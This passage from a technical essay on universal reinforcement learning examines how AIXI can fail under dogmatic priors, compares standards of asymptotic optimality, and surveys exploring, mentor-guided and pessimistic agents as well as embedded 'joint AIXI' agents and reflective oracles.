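By definition, AIXI has the highest possible intelligence score if the measure and the agent use the same prior. If AIXI instead has a dogmatic prior chosen to enforce a bad policy, its score on the ordinary measure can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. AIXI can also score badly when the measure has the strange prior. Suppose the measure puts 99% of its weight on an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Under some universal priors, even a policy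 of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the prior, but it is too weak. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy. Suppose a rival does better than a policy $\pi$ in some environment. Then the two must choose different actions after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give reward 1 forever after $\pi$'s action and 0 forever after any other, so the rival does worse than $\pi$ there.

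*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality and self-optimization among AIXI's merits, then gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail. Self-optimization refers to Hutter's theorem that if some sequence of policies approaches the best possible value in every environment of a class, the Bayesian agent does too. The class of all computable environments doesn't meet this condition, as the one-way door shows. An agent still in the room should leave if the far side is good and stay if it is bad, so no single policy comes close to the best value in both worlds.

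The failures extend to simple tasks. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and a certain policy gets every third bit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, whereas random guessing would get half. In a bandit problem, where several slot-machine arms have unknown average payouts, AIXI can stay forever on any arm that pays more than nothing.

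Leike and Hutter note that an agent that looks only one step ahead succeeds at predicting bits, because it judges each bit separately. Where the policy is consistently wrong, the agent comes to expect almost no reward from following it, so it risks little by trying the other bit. The first reward for doing so rules out $D$. An agent with a longer horizon also counts the future rewards from every third bit, so it keeps following the policy.

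### Orseau's proof for every prior

Replacing the dogmatic prior with a better one would not guarantee that AIXI acts optimally. Five years earlier, Orseau had already shown in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can fail to act optimally under any static prior, meaning one that the designer fixes at the start and that changes only through Bayes' rule.

The relevant standard is asymptotic optimality. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its value approaches the best value available from the history it has reached. The policy may make any number of mistakes at first.

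The proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses an environment $\mu$ with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of ½. The exploratory action sends the agent down a corridor that gives no reward and eventually leads back to the start. The corridor gets longer the later the agent enters, so that for an agent entering at step $t$, all but $1/t$ of the remaining discounted weight falls on steps inside it. If each step's weight is 0.99 times the previous one's, the corridor is about 460 steps long at step 100 and about 1,375 at step one million.

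Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in this environment. Each time it entered the corridor at step $t$, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$. By on-policy value convergence, AIXI's estimate of that value would also go to zero.

But AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value can't go to zero. The environment $\mu$ is deterministic and has given probability 1 to everything so far, so its posterior weight is at least its prior weight $w_\mu$. Always taking the safe action has value ½ in $\mu$, so it has value at least $w_\mu/2$ under the mixture. AIXI picks the policy with the highest value under the mixture, so its estimate is never lower than that. The assumption therefore leads to a contradiction, so after some step $t_0$ AIXI never explores again.

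Now take a second environment that is identical up to $t_0$, but where the exploratory action yields a reward of 1 forever after that. The two environments differ only in how they respond to an action the agent no longer takes, so it receives the same percepts and makes the same choices in both. In the second environment, it keeps getting ½ per step when it could get 1. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

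The argument holds for any prior that gives $\mu$ a positive weight $w_\mu$. A smaller $w_\mu$ may delay $t_0$ but can't remove it. The agent's accurate beliefs about its own policy even contribute to the failure, because they make endless exploring look as bad as it is in $\mu$. The agent then stops exploring, and if the world changes later, it has no way of noticing.

### Would a reasonable prior open the door?

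One could object that nobody would choose the dogmatic prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the universal computers behind their bad priors are unnatural. But guaranteeing that a chosen prior isn't a bad one would require a test that separates reasonable priors from unreasonable ones.

One candidate test counts the extra bits needed to run one universal computer's programs on another. If few bits are enough in both directions, nothing simple on one computer is very complicated on the other. This test rules out some bad priors, such as the "indifference prior" that Leike and Hutter built for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. It comes from a computer that reads $m$ random bits, which determine which of the agent's first $m$ actions are reversed. Every pattern of reversals is equally likely, so the agent's actions make no difference to what it expects to see, and all policies are equally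 good. An ordinary program needs $m$ extra bits to run on this computer, so for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, a limit of 100 bits would exclude the computer.

The dogmatic prior also passes this test easily. An ordinary program needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits to run on the dogmatic computer, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 20 for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. The extra bits needed in the other direction include a description of the policy, which may be long for a complicated policy but is short for "never open the door". The test also requires choosing a reference computer to compare others with. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by letting universal computers simulate one another at random and looking for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists.

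A second test could require the prior to be even-handed. A program for a far side that pays 0 and one for a far side that pays 1 can differ in a single digit, so it seems fair to give them equal weight. The agent then values leaving at 0.5. It would leave a room that paid 0.4, which a dogmatic agent wouldn't do, but it would stay forever in a room that paid 0.6, even if the far side paid 1. In general, with a one-way door and these two hypotheses, the agent leaves only if its probability for the good side exceeds what the room pays, so only a dogmatic prior would keep it in a terrible room.

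The reply therefore has some force against the most extreme cases, since an agent whose prior nobody has rigged is unlikely to be 99% sure that every deviation leads to ruin. However, Orseau's theorem applies to even-handed priors too, so no choice of prior makes AIXI asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. A bad choice of universal computer does less harm to Solomonoff induction than to AIXI, because the data keep arriving whatever the predictor believes.

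Restricting the possible environments works better than restricting the prior. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent becomes asymptotically optimal if its mixture contains only worlds with finitely many states, where it can always get from any state to any other, and if the number of future steps it cares about keeps growing. The agent can then recover from any action, and exploring everything takes a vanishing share of those future steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the agent's horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can trap it even in these worlds.

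Another response is that the agent in the room has done nothing wrong. Given its beliefs, it does better by staying (0.5) than by opening the door (0.4), and walking through a one-way door against the odds isn't intelligent. A reader made a similar point in an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asking why the paper didn't simply conclude that Bayesian optimality is preferable to asymptotic optimality. The answer was that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so one can say little about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn. The agent's choice is optimal given its beliefs, but those beliefs may still be bad. Agents that explore more than AIXI can meet the asymptotic standard, but they do so by opening doors that would be safer left shut.

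### Sellers and players who stop experimenting

Economists had described the same problem long before AIXI. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), Michael Rothschild considered a seller who can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. Each customer is like one pull on a two-armed slot machine. Rothschild showed that, with positive probability, a seller who maximizes expected discounted profit settles on the less profitable price and never tries the other again.

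Suppose, for example, that the seller knows the usual price earns an average of 0.5 per customer. A new price earns 1 whenever somebody buys, and the seller considers every chance of a purchase between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each customer's profit counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one's. The seller tries the new price because it has the same expected profit as the usual one and trying it provides information. If the first two customers refuse, the estimated chance of a purchase falls to one quarter, and another trial is no longer worthwhile. If the true chance is 0.7, the first two customers both refuse with probability 9%, so the seller has at least a 9% chance of permanently giving up the better price.

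Unlike the agent, who can't return through the door, this seller can go back to the new price. The seller also began with no bias against that price. Unlucky results with two customers were enough to make the seller abandon it, and that decision cut off further evidence. Rothschild concluded from this that stores facing identical customers can end up charging different prices permanently.

In games, the untested belief is about what other people would do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only their own strategy, so each strategy is a best response to what the others would actually do, including in situations that never come up. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine required only that each player choose a best response to their own beliefs, and that those beliefs match what the player observes when everyone follows their strategy. The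 beliefs can still be wrong about what others would do in situations that never come up.

Suppose a firm is considering entering a market. It earns 0 if it stays out, earns 2 if it enters and the established company tolerates it, and loses 1 if it enters and the company starts a price war. The firm thinks a price war is 80% likely, so it expects to lose 0.4 by entering and stays out. The established company would in fact tolerate it. Every year the firm correctly predicts that it will see one seller and no price war, so it can stay out forever. These strategies are a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the firm could gain 2 by entering.

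## Opening the door: exploration, traps and caution

Suppose the agent in the room sometimes takes an action it considers worse. On-policy value convergence holds for every policy, so the agent still learns how much reward its own behaviour brings. That behaviour now includes opening doors, and the agent can't predict the results accurately while it is wrong about what is behind them.

A short calculation makes this precise. Let $\sigma$ be a policy the agent thinks poorly of. Suppose that the agent's own policy $\pi$ always has a chance of at least $p$ of acting as $\sigma$ would for the next $h$ steps. Let $D(\sigma)$ be the total variation distance between the agent's forecast of those steps and the truth when $\sigma$ chooses the actions, and let $D(\pi)$ be the same distance when $\pi$ does. Any sequence of actions that $\sigma$ could produce has at least $p$ times the probability under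 $\pi$ that it has under $\sigma$, so

$$D(\pi)\ \ge\ p\,D(\sigma).$$

By the merging theorem $D(\pi)$ goes to zero along the actual history, so $D(\sigma)$ also goes to zero if $p$ stays above some fixed number. With $p=0.01$, the agent's error about $\sigma$ is at most 100 times its error about its own future. For the same reason, beliefs about what follows a 1 become accurate when the source prints a 1 a tenth of the time. An agent, however, can set $p$ itself. (Some theorists also use exploration to define what an untaken action would bring about, for agents that know their own code.)

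With a fixed $p$, the agent wastes a fixed share of its time forever, so it has to explore less often as time goes on. It also has to explore for many steps in a row. If something valuable lies at the end of a ten-step corridor, and the agent takes each step towards it with probability 1%, independently, it walks the whole corridor on one attempt in $10^{20}$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that an agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon, which is the number of steps after which the remaining discount weight is negligible (459 in the earlier example with a discount of 0.99 per step). It must keep exploring because the world may change after it stops, as in Orseau's proof.

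### Three versions of eventual optimality

AIXI fails the standard of asymptotic optimality because a gap can remain between the best value still available, $V^*_\mu$, and the value of its own policy. At step $t$ the gap is

$$g_t=V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}).$$

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) called a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if $g_t$ goes to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average $\frac1t\sum_{k\le t}g_k$ does. In random environments, each limit must hold with probability 1. Leike added optimality in mean, which requires the expected value of $g_t$ to go to zero. Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

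A slot machine with one arm that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0 shows the difference between strong and weak optimality. A policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 mistakes in its first million steps. With the discount of 0.99, its gap is at least 0.01 at each mistake, so it is not strongly optimal. It is weakly optimal, because the mistakes become so rare that the average gap goes to zero.

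### What no policy can do

Lattimore and Hutter showed that if the discount is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. They start with a world where "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. With a discount of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry about a quarter of the remaining weight, so a policy that is about to play down 29 times in a row has a value of at most 3/8, where ½ was available. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so after some time it never does it again. A second world differs only in that, after that time, 29 downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 forever. The policy receives the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same and never unlocks the higher reward. Its value stays at or below ½, while playing down from then on is worth about ¾.

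No deterministic computable policy is weakly optimal. In a counterexample resembling Putnam's, the environment runs the policy's program and gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy chooses and 1 for any other.

Under some discounts, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, even an incomputable one. If step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, an agent at step 1,000 gives everything after step 2,000 as much total weight as the thousand steps before it. Exploring for an entire horizon therefore takes about as many steps as the agent has already taken. An agent that does this infinitely often never brings the average gap between its value and the optimal value to zero, and one that stops exploring can miss a change in the world.

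For the 0.99 discount, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal policy. It lists all deterministic computable environments, assumes that the first one consistent with the history is true, and plays the best policy for it. At step $k$ it also starts, with probability $1/k$, a burst of about $\log k$ random actions. Over a million steps, there are about 14 bursts and, with natural logarithms, roughly 100 random actions. If the assumed environment kept leading the agent to play badly, infinitely many bursts would begin when the error mattered. Each would have the same small but positive chance of finding the best actions, so with probability 1 some burst would find them and show that the assumed environment was wrong.

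*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the impossibility results for strong optimality and for far-sighted discounts apply only to deterministic policies. A random policy can explore infinitely often even if its chance of exploring shrinks to zero, because chances such as $1/t$ add up without limit. A small chance of exploring lowers the policy's value only slightly.

### Thompson sampling

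William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems. In the version Leike analysed, the agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current posterior weights. It follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, which is the time until only a negligible share of the discount weight remains. Then it updates its weights and draws again. The share that counts as negligible shrinks over time, so the horizons get longer if the discount is geometric.

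At the one-way door, each draw has a 40% chance of selecting an environment where the far side is good, in which case the agent walks out. The agent has about a 0.6% chance of still being in the room after ten draws. If the agent can come back, walking out tests an overoptimistic hypothesis, which then loses its weight. The best policy under an overly pessimistic hypothesis might never test that hypothesis, but the agent will sometimes draw a better environment and then receive higher rewards than the pessimistic hypothesis predicted. The true environment's weight doesn't go to zero, so the agent always has a chance of drawing it.

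Leike proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, whatever the discount. His proof uses the inequality above. If an environment keeps a posterior weight of at least $w$, the agent has a chance of at least $w^2$ of drawing it twice in a row, which covers a full horizon from any step between the two draws. With $w=0.1$, the agent's forecasts for that environment's best policy are therefore at most 100 times as wrong as those for its own behaviour. Let $\rho$ be the environment it draws, and write $\pi^*_\mu$ and $\pi^*_\rho$ for the best policies in $\mu$ and $\rho$. Late enough, and with high probability, $\rho$ and $\mu$ agree on the value of each of these policies to within some small $3\beta$, so

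$$V^*_\mu\ <\ V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho+3\beta\ \le\ V^*_\rho+3\beta\ <\ V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu+6\beta.$$

The policy that the agent follows is then within $6\beta$ of the best.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent keeps following the policy it drew even when another action would be better. In Leike's example, exploring takes two unrewarded steps in a row. After the first, the best move in the true world is to turn back, but the agent continues. With a discount of 0.9, its value at that point is at least 0.045 below the optimum, and this happens infinitely often. Leike left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) lists it as weakly optimal.

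Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward while exploring. In one example, a slot machine has 101 arms. Arm 1 pays 0.95, one of the other hundred pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with arm 1 and earns 5 units less than the best arm would pay. Thompson sampling never draws an environment in which arm 1 is best, so it tries about 50 other arms and loses about 50 units. In Aslanides's grid, none of 50 runs of Thompson sampling found the dispenser in the first 49 steps, and its early progress was much slower than that of the simplified AIXI.

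### Agents that look for information

An agent that uses Thompson sampling learns about an action only if that action is part of the best policy for some environment the agent considers plausible. Orseau and colleagues designed agents that ignore rewards and try to learn as much as possible about which environment they are in. The information-seeking agent maximises the expected drop in the entropy of its posterior weights. At odds of 60 to 40, the entropy is about 0.97 bits, and opening the door would bring it to zero, so this agent opens the door at once.

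An older design, the entropy-seeking agent, prefers whatever percepts it finds hardest to predict. If a screen in the room shows a fair coin toss at every step, each toss is worth 1 bit to this agent, more than the 0.97 bits it can get once from the door, so it watches the screen forever. The information-seeking agent gives the tosses no value because they carry no information about the environment. In Aslanides's simulations, entropy-seeking agents likewise became fixated on a source of noise, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, an information-seeking agent's forecasts become accurate even for policies it doesn't follow.

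Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines this agent with AIXI. At each decision it calculates the most information it could expect to gain within its horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, it follows the information-seeking policy for an effective horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would. In the room, the threshold eventually falls below 0.97 bits, and BayesExp leaves.

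Exploration becomes rare because there is a limited amount to learn. An agent whose prior has an entropy of 20 bits can expect to learn at most 20 bits in total. If it starts a burst of exploration only when it expects to gain at least a tenth of a bit, then on average, under its prior, it will make at most 200 bursts. When BayesExp isn't exploring, it expects to learn little from any course of action within its horizon, so its forecasts for all of them are about right. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

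*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructed the first policy shown to be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. The policy, called Inq (the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), explores with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain from exploring for various lengths of time. As the information runs out, this probability goes to zero, and so does the reward lost to exploring. The proof requires a bounded horizon. Inq's optimality doesn't contradict the 2011 result, because its choices are random.

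Optimism could also lead an agent to try the door, even if it isn't seeking information. The agents in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) act on favourable hypotheses until experience refutes them. They achieve asymptotic optimality in any finite or compact class of environments, but such an agent in the room would also walk out without hesitating.

### What the standard doesn't count

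Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with what is still attainable. If the far side gives a reward of 0, an agent that walks out has no gap from then on, because no policy could get anything from there. It also has no gap after leaving if the far side is good. An agent that stays in the room has a gap of 0.5 forever if the far side is good, and none if it is bad. The standard therefore penalises only the agent that never opens the door. Lattimore and Hutter noted in 2011 that a policy can count as optimal after leading the agent into an inescapable "hell".

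Regret, a stricter measure, is the total reward an agent forgoes compared with one that knew the environment from the start and chose the best policy for it. At the door, no policy keeps regret low in both worlds. If the agent leaves at the start with probability $q$ and otherwise stays forever, it loses on average $0.5(1-q)$ per step in the good world and $0.5q$ in the bad one, so in at least one world it loses an average of at least 0.25 per step.

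The conflict disappears in environments that Leike calls recoverable, where an agent that has behaved badly for a long time can switch to the best policy and expect almost the same value as one that followed it all along. In these environments, under mild conditions on the discount, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret per step that goes to zero. This includes Thompson sampling. In other environments, an asymptotically optimal agent has to examine every trap, since each might hide a treasure. Leike gives Toby Ord's summary of the dilemma, that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

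### An agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues proved this in a 2020 paper. They show that if the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1, then a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries everything. More precisely, for any computable policy, any number of steps, and any recurring situation that a program can recognise, the agent will with probability 1 follow that policy for that many steps from that situation infinitely often.

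To see why, imagine that the agent has jumped off a certain ledge seven times and never jumps again, although it keeps passing the ledge. Another computable world is identical except that an eighth jump leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever. The agent never makes that jump, so its history is the same in both worlds. In the second world, jumping has value 1, but the agent's own value keeps falling short of 1 by some margin because its actual world has no state that gives reward 1 forever. The agent is therefore not strongly optimal, so a strongly optimal agent must jump an eighth time and, by the same argument, a ninth.

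Suppose each jump destroys the agent with probability 0.1%. Its chance of surviving 5,000 jumps is about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving unlimited jumps is zero. The general theorem says that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some computable policy would have at least a fixed chance of bringing it about. So either the agent is destroyed or its destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because anything able to act in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. The same result holds for a weakly optimal agent, except that the dangerous situation has to make up a lasting share of its time. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without the assumption about heaven.

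The theorem doesn't say when this happens, so an agent might work well for a very long time first. It also assumes that the agent rules out no computable world. Someone who gave zero prior probability to worlds where the eighth jump leads to paradise would not have to jump, but would lose the guarantee in those worlds.

AIXI's reluctance to explore looks less like a defect in an example from Cohen and colleagues. One action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives either 0 forever or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior probability of one half to 0 forever and uses a discount of 0.9. At the start, trying the risky action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent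 stops trying it. It may be missing a reward of 1 per step, but the chance is too small to justify giving up a certain ½ to check.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues replace asymptotic optimality with the more modest goal of performing at least as well as a mentor, who might be a human or an existing policy that people trust. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to the mentor. At each step, it either picks the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior or lets the mentor choose. The probability of deferring rises with the information Mentee expects to gain about the environment and about how the mentor behaves. If Mentee's horizon is bounded, its performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. In a simple simulated world with traps, Mentee outperformed both the asymptotically optimal agents and its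 own weak mentor.

One alternative is to let the agent explore while a human blocks dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is preferable if the human can recognise the danger in time. In a complicated environment, though, a person may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and so may not recognise it when the agent begins it.

In the room, the mentor decides how much Mentee learns about the door. If the mentor goes out, Mentee learns what is there, but both are at risk. If the mentor never goes out, Mentee can match the mentor without knowing what is on the far side. But Mentee is cautious only when it explores. If it gave the good far side a probability of 60% instead of 40%, it would expect a reward of 0.6 per step from leaving and would walk out without consulting the mentor.

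Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) makes those choices cautious too. Its agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest. Suppose the posterior probability that the far side is good is 95%. AIXI would leave, expecting 0.95 per step. With $\beta=0.99$, the pessimistic agent must also include the bad world, so it values leaving at 0 and staying at 0.5.

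This agent also defers to a mentor at some steps, with a probability that goes to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Under an assumption about which world-models the agent considers, Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as the designer wants, not cause unprecedented events. The designer doesn't need to list the events in advance. The mechanism resembles the dogmatic prior but is more useful here. For any event that has never happened, there can be a world-model that fits the past as well as the true one but predicts reward 0 forever after the event. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep that model in the set, the agent always treats the event as ruinous. Offline reinforcement learning uses a related pessimism about actions missing from its data.

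The pessimistic agent stays safe by leaving some of its beliefs uncorrected. If the far side of the door is good but the mentor never goes there, the agent keeps valuing it at 0.

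## An agent that predicts its own actions along with the world

AIXI and the exploring agents that improve on it are Cartesian agents, which assign no probability to their own actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter compare this to playing a video game, where the player watches a screen and presses buttons but has no reason to think the game is also running the player.

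When a program runs on a physical computer, the same laws produce its percepts and its actions. The most direct way to build this into a universal agent is to treat the history of actions and percepts as one sequence and let $M$ predict all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Other researchers had usually assumed that this design fails, but apparently none had proved it.

### What an action reveals

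Let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ an action that the agent is considering. Joint AIXI's probability for the percept $e$ is

$$M(e\mid ha)=\frac{M(hae)}{M(ha)}.$$

The agent then plans ahead with these probabilities much as AIXI does with its own. The difference is that $M(ha)$ includes a probability for the action. Supposing an action can therefore change the agent's beliefs about the world before the world has responded.

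Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. The first makes action 1 90% likely and a good outcome 20% likely. The second makes action 1 10% likely and a good outcome 80% likely. Under both, the action has no effect on the outcome. A Cartesian agent ignores how likely each hypothesis made its action, so it expects a good outcome with probability $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.8=0.5$ whatever it does. The joint agent treats action 1 as evidence for the first hypothesis and raises that hypothesis's weight to 0.9. It expects a good outcome with probability $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=0.26$ after action 1 and, by the same calculation, 0.74 after action 0, so it chooses action 0. If a good outcome were worth 1 and action 1 paid a bonus of 0.1, the Cartesian agent would take the bonus and the joint agent would turn it down.

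In general, the joint agent gives hypothesis $\nu_i$ the weight

$$w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{M(ha)},$$

where $w_i$ is its prior weight and $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability it assigns to the entire history, actions included. (The formula as Wyeth and Hutter print it leaves out $w_i$, but the sum it comes from contains it.) A Cartesian agent multiplies $w_i$ by the probability of the percepts alone, given the actions.

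Decision theorists call the joint agent's method evidential because it judges an action by what learning of that action would indicate about the world. The Cartesian agent's method is causal, or interventional. It treats the action as an intervention, which can affect later events but gives no evidence about the earlier state of the world. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the joint agent uses $P(e\mid a)$ and the Cartesian agent uses $P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))$.

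The evidence from actions can overwhelm the evidence from outcomes. Suppose a good outcome comes 20% of the time, and the joint agent takes action 0 ten times and sees two good outcomes. The outcomes favour the first hypothesis by $4^6$, or about 4,000 to 1, but the actions favour the second by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The agent therefore favours the second hypothesis by about 850,000 to 1 and still expects a good outcome 80% of the time.

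The agent actually always takes action 0 in a world where 20% of outcomes are good, and neither hypothesis describes this. If the agent's policy is computable, $M$ also contains a hypothesis that does, and it soon outweighs the other two. But joint AIXI's policy is not even lower semicomputable, so the process that generates its history lies outside the mixture and Solomonoff's theorem does not apply.

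How much the agent learns from its own action also depends on the prior. If the two policies and the two worlds in the example came in all four combinations, each with weight one quarter, the agent would learn about its policy from action 1 but nothing about the world. It would assign probability 0.5 to a good outcome whichever action it took. Wyeth and Hutter show more generally that if the weight of each policy-environment pair is the product of a policy weight and an environment weight, conditioning on the action recovers AIXI's mixture, up to a constant factor.

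*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, measures how far a prior departs from this independence. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, the measure is

$$\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

In the two-hypothesis example, each pair has weight ½, whereas independence would give ¼, so the policy and the world share 1 bit of information. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always makes the two dependent to some degree. A world that contains two agents running the same program is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so it gets more weight.

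### Paid to repeat itself

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in an environment where the action is 0 or 1, there are no observations, and the reward equals the action. Written as one sequence, the history looks like 00 11 11 00, which is the copying pattern that unnormalised $M$ can fail to learn. The agent's actions are the free bits and its rewards are the copies. So for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct reward falls to, say, 0.9 or lower infinitely often.

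The probability that joint AIXI gives to all the rewards so far, given the actions, is the product of its probabilities at each step. Each imperfect prediction multiplies the product by at most 0.9, and later successes can't raise it. After 44 such steps it is below 1%, and it tends to zero. AIXI's mixture includes the copying environment, which gives these rewards probability 1, so AIXI's product never falls below that environment's prior weight. Joint AIXI's product therefore eventually falls below any fixed fraction of AIXI's, which means its mixture does not dominate AIXI's and the error bounds that follow from dominance don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate the joint one either, since learning from actions should sometimes improve predictions.

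Normalising helps here, as it did for selected bits. Suppose the environment is deterministic and lower semicomputable, and it keeps producing percepts. Then for any sequence of actions,

$$M_{\text{norm}}(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\to1,$$

where $e_t$ is the percept that actually follows. To prove this, one runs the environment's program on the actions taken until it prints the next percept. This gives a computable rule that fixes the percept bits and leaves the action bits free, so the 2011 theorem on selected bits applies. Like that theorem, the result gives no rate and leaves out randomness. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random environments, although the question is open. AIXI's own mixture has neither limitation.

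Both theorems let an adversary choose the actions, because joint AIXI's policy lies outside its hypothesis class and Wyeth and Hutter see no useful guarantee about what it will do. This assumption may be too pessimistic, since an agent that had understood the copying environment would take action 1 every time, and $M$ predicts an endless run of 1s well. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence of actions on which its predictions fail.

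### The button it didn't press

The theorems also cover only the percept that follows the action taken. Wyeth and Hutter do not work out what joint AIXI believes would follow the other action, but the earlier argument about a 1 after a long run of 0s can be adapted to that case.

Suppose the agent has alternated between 0 and 1 for $t$ steps, has always received a reward equal to its action, and now considers breaking the pattern. A program must specify $t$, which takes about $K(t)$ bits, to produce a history that follows the pattern for exactly $t$ steps and then breaks it. It then needs only a few more bits to print either reward. $M$'s probability for the wrong reward therefore never falls below some positive constant, however many times the agent has seen the reward match its action. Normalising can only raise this probability.

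A Cartesian agent has a related problem. The hypothesis "the reward equals the action until the agent breaks the pattern" fits everything the agent has seen, so its odds relative to plain copying never change. But for this agent, a hypothesis that singles out step $t$ needs extra bits to specify $t$. Around the millionth step, "the reward equals the action, except now" typically needs about 20 bits more than plain copying, which makes it about a million times less likely. For the joint agent, that hypothesis has no such disadvantage, because every explanation of the break in the pattern, including the one with plain copying, already has to specify $t$.

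If the agent had chosen its actions by tossing a coin, neither problem would arise, because the coin and the copying rule together are a computable source that gives each action probability ½.

### Making room for the agent in its own hypotheses

Joint AIXI runs into trouble because it is too powerful to appear in its own hypothesis class. Adding its policy to the class doesn't help, since the larger class leads to different beliefs and so to a different policy, which may again be missing.

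Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, solve this problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this machine output 1 with probability greater than $q$?", where the machine may itself consult the oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals $q$, which avoids contradictions. For example, suppose a machine asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½ and then does the opposite of what the oracle says. If the oracle always says "yes", the machine always outputs 0, and if it always says "no", the machine always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

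With a reflective oracle, an agent that plans over all oracle machines is itself an oracle machine, so its hypothesis class can include the world with the agent in it. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. The agent's mixture dominates the true process for actions and percepts together, so Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem applies to both. At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious advantage because an algorithm for the agent can keep improving its answers for as long as it runs.

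Meulemans and colleagues build such agents, using a single mixture to predict both actions and percepts. They also propose an alternative to the reflective oracle, because a reflective oracle can arbitrarily assign the probability that a machine never answers to the outputs 0 or 1. Their reflective universal inductor leaves that probability unassigned, as Solomonoff's $M$ does. But a program can query it only a limited number of times per symbol, so their agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

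None of this corrects the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes, and the merging theorem constrains those beliefs very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make every agent's policy the best response and that the agents' observations never contradict. The agents are again in a self-confirming equilibrium, even though they now predict their own actions correctly.

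### An agent unsure what it will do next

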